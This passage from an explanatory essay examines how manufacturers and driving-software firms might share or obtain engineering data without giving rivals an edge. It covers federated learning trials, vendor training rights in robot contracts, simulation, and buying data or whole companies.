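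The study is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, who may not know all the reasons executives turn down a proposal. The findings still fit those of Kuo and colleagues, whose interviewees also had more difficulty with organisations and contracts than with technology. Companies need a reason to share data, which better tools do not provide even though they make sharing easier.

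### Federated trials with real and imaginary competitors

Some interviewees favoured what they called "untrusted collaborations", in which companies learn from one another's data without exchanging it. One said his company was developing federated learning for this purpose. He mentioned improvements of 30% to 40% in healthcare, but named no study and gave no results for driving.

Published trials in engineering mostly use simulated competitors. *On the Federated Learning Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2024) describes training among four "industrial clients", but these are a bus, a truck and two cars from one research dataset, with roughly 1,400 to 2,100 training images each. *Sense4FL* (2025) tests a way of choosing which vehicles should take part, using street scenes from nuImages, a public image collection. Both are useful tests of the technology, but neither involved participants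 who risked exposing secrets or losing customers.

Other work deals with vehicles that one company could control. RISE, a Swedish research institute, and Zenseact, which develops driving software for Volvo Cars, studied how cars can jointly train a model to detect obstacles without sending their images to a data centre. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* also covers how to pass what one generation of cars has learned on to the next. A car maker has good reasons to train a model this way within its own fleet, because video is expensive to transmit and shows people's faces. It loses no competitive advantage by doing so, since all the cars are its own.

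*FedADAS* (2026) comes closer to what competitors would need, although it names no competing car makers. It used federated distillation to train up to 115 simulated vehicles with different AI models to recognise when a driver yawns. Like Lhasa's exchange of labels, this method lets each participant keep its own type of model.

Trials that split one dataset have an advantage, which is that researchers can also train on all the records together and see how much accuracy federated learning sacrifices. Let $e$ be a model's average error. The share of pooling's benefit that a firm keeps is

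$$\text{share kept} = \frac{e_{\text{alone}} - e_{\text{federated}}}{e_{\text{alone}} - e_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The test of tool wear by Khan and colleagues, in which three imaginary sites had similar milling data, gives these shares:

| Site | Share kept, sensor readings | Share kept, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the most records | 46% | 95% |
| B | 91% | 97% |
| C | 87% | 98% |

With photographs, federated training was almost as good for every site as pooling. But site A already had a fairly good model of its own for sensor readings, so it had little to gain from pooling, and the small loss of accuracy from federated training removed more than half of that gain.

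Real competitors usually cannot compare a joint model with one trained on pooled data, because they would have to pool the data they want to keep separate. They can compare the joint model with their own, and they could use a public dataset, split into parts, to estimate how much performance is lost by keeping data separate. Published results of this kind from competing machine builders are hard to find. For now, the drug makers' projects provide the best evidence that federated learning works between rivals, and the tests on milling and machine data mainly show that it can work on engineering records.

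### Training rights in a robot contract

A manufacturer may contribute to a shared model without joining an alliance. When it buys robots, the contract may allow the vendor to train on whatever the robots record. *Who owns the experience your AI learns?* (Neely, 2026) summarises a paper by the consultancy Future Today Strategy Group that uses the welding robot maker Path Robotics as an example. Path Robotics credits production data from individual welding cells for improvements delivered to its whole fleet. If a worker explains why a robot failed on an awkward joint, the vendor can use the explanation to improve the robots of every customer.

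Suppose pump maker A has ten welding cells and its rival B has two, and each cell produces 100 useful corrections a year. The robot vendor's model learns from all 1,200. If error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, A's error is about 9% lower than if the model had learned only from its own cells, and B's is 59% lower. A might well refuse to pool its welding data with B directly, but it may have agreed to much the same thing when it signed the contract for its robots.

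In *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, Stapp (2026) advises buyers to settle four rights separately: who owns the source data, who may train on them, who owns a model adapted to one site, and who may use that model in operation. Buyers should also secure a permanent licence and the documentation, so they can keep their own configuration when the contract ends. Large buyers increasingly negotiate these points, but a pump maker that orders two robots probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms or buy elsewhere.

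Such a contract is also hard to undo, and it is hard to pay contributors fairly. Stapp points out that there is no straightforward way to measure one site's contribution to a shared model or to make the model unlearn it. The arrangement keeps raw files away from rivals and largely avoids the first-mover disadvantage, because the vendor collects data from all its customers automatically and bears the cost of preparing them. But the customer can still lose its advantage over competitors, and may not have considered this before signing.

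### Making one's own data

A firm can avoid all four reasons for refusing by generating the data itself. The driving companies in Sandhaus and colleagues' study stage accidents with test vehicles, simulate rare situations that their experts think plausible, and automatically create variations of real near-crashes. If a child once ran into the road from behind a van, the company can simulate the same scene in rain, at dusk or with a faster child. Its rivals learn nothing from this, and their models don't improve.

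The cost of generating data depends on the kind of data. A pump maker that wants 10,000 flow simulations of different impellers, each taking three hours, could run them on 100 computers in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. For a model that predicts efficiency from an impeller's shape, this may be cheaper than negotiating with a competitor.

Simulation is less useful for failures. An engineer simulating how a bearing wears in slurry has to enter a rule for how sand damages steel. A model trained on the results can learn that rule, but not that a certain grease breaks down after two summers if nobody knew to include it. A competitor's logs are valuable mainly because they record such unexpected failures. The pump maker could instead run bearings to failure on a test bench, which provides real data but takes much longer and covers only the conditions its engineers thought to test.

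Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of their knowledge by jointly building a standard set of dangerous scenarios and testing their vehicles on it in simulation. Each company would keep its data and solutions to itself. Companies have an interest in helping to set the standards by which regulators and the public will judge them. Pump makers could similarly agree on a test with a set amount and grain size of sand. Agreeing on it would reveal which conditions cause trouble, but not how each firm deals with them.

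### Buying the data, or the company

A buyer can also pay for records outright. Brown discusses Google's proposal to buy business data from Spirit Airlines, reportedly for $10 million. The data include years of internal communications and operational records, with identifying details removed, and Google has said it could use them to develop products and train AI models. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in 2024 and again in 2025. A bankrupt company has less to lose if a competitor improves, and its creditors may want the cash. The same might be true of a pump maker that is closing down, whose failure logs could be worth more than its used machines.

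Buying a whole company goes further, because the buyer receives the profits of both firms. In the earlier example with 700 and 300 records and very similar pumps, full pooling reduced the larger firm's profit by 4.3%, but raised the smaller firm's by 30% and their combined profit by about 10%. If the larger firm owned the smaller one, it would therefore gain from the exchange it had refused, even if the two kept competing as before. It would also no longer need to worry about leaks to that rival or about which firm contributed first.

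Buying a rival for its data costs far more than a data contract, and competition authorities may block the purchase if the two firms have a large share of the market. Buyers seldom disclose how much of the price was for data, so it is hard to tell how often data is the motive. A firm that buys one rival still has to decide whether to share with the others, and it has more data to protect.
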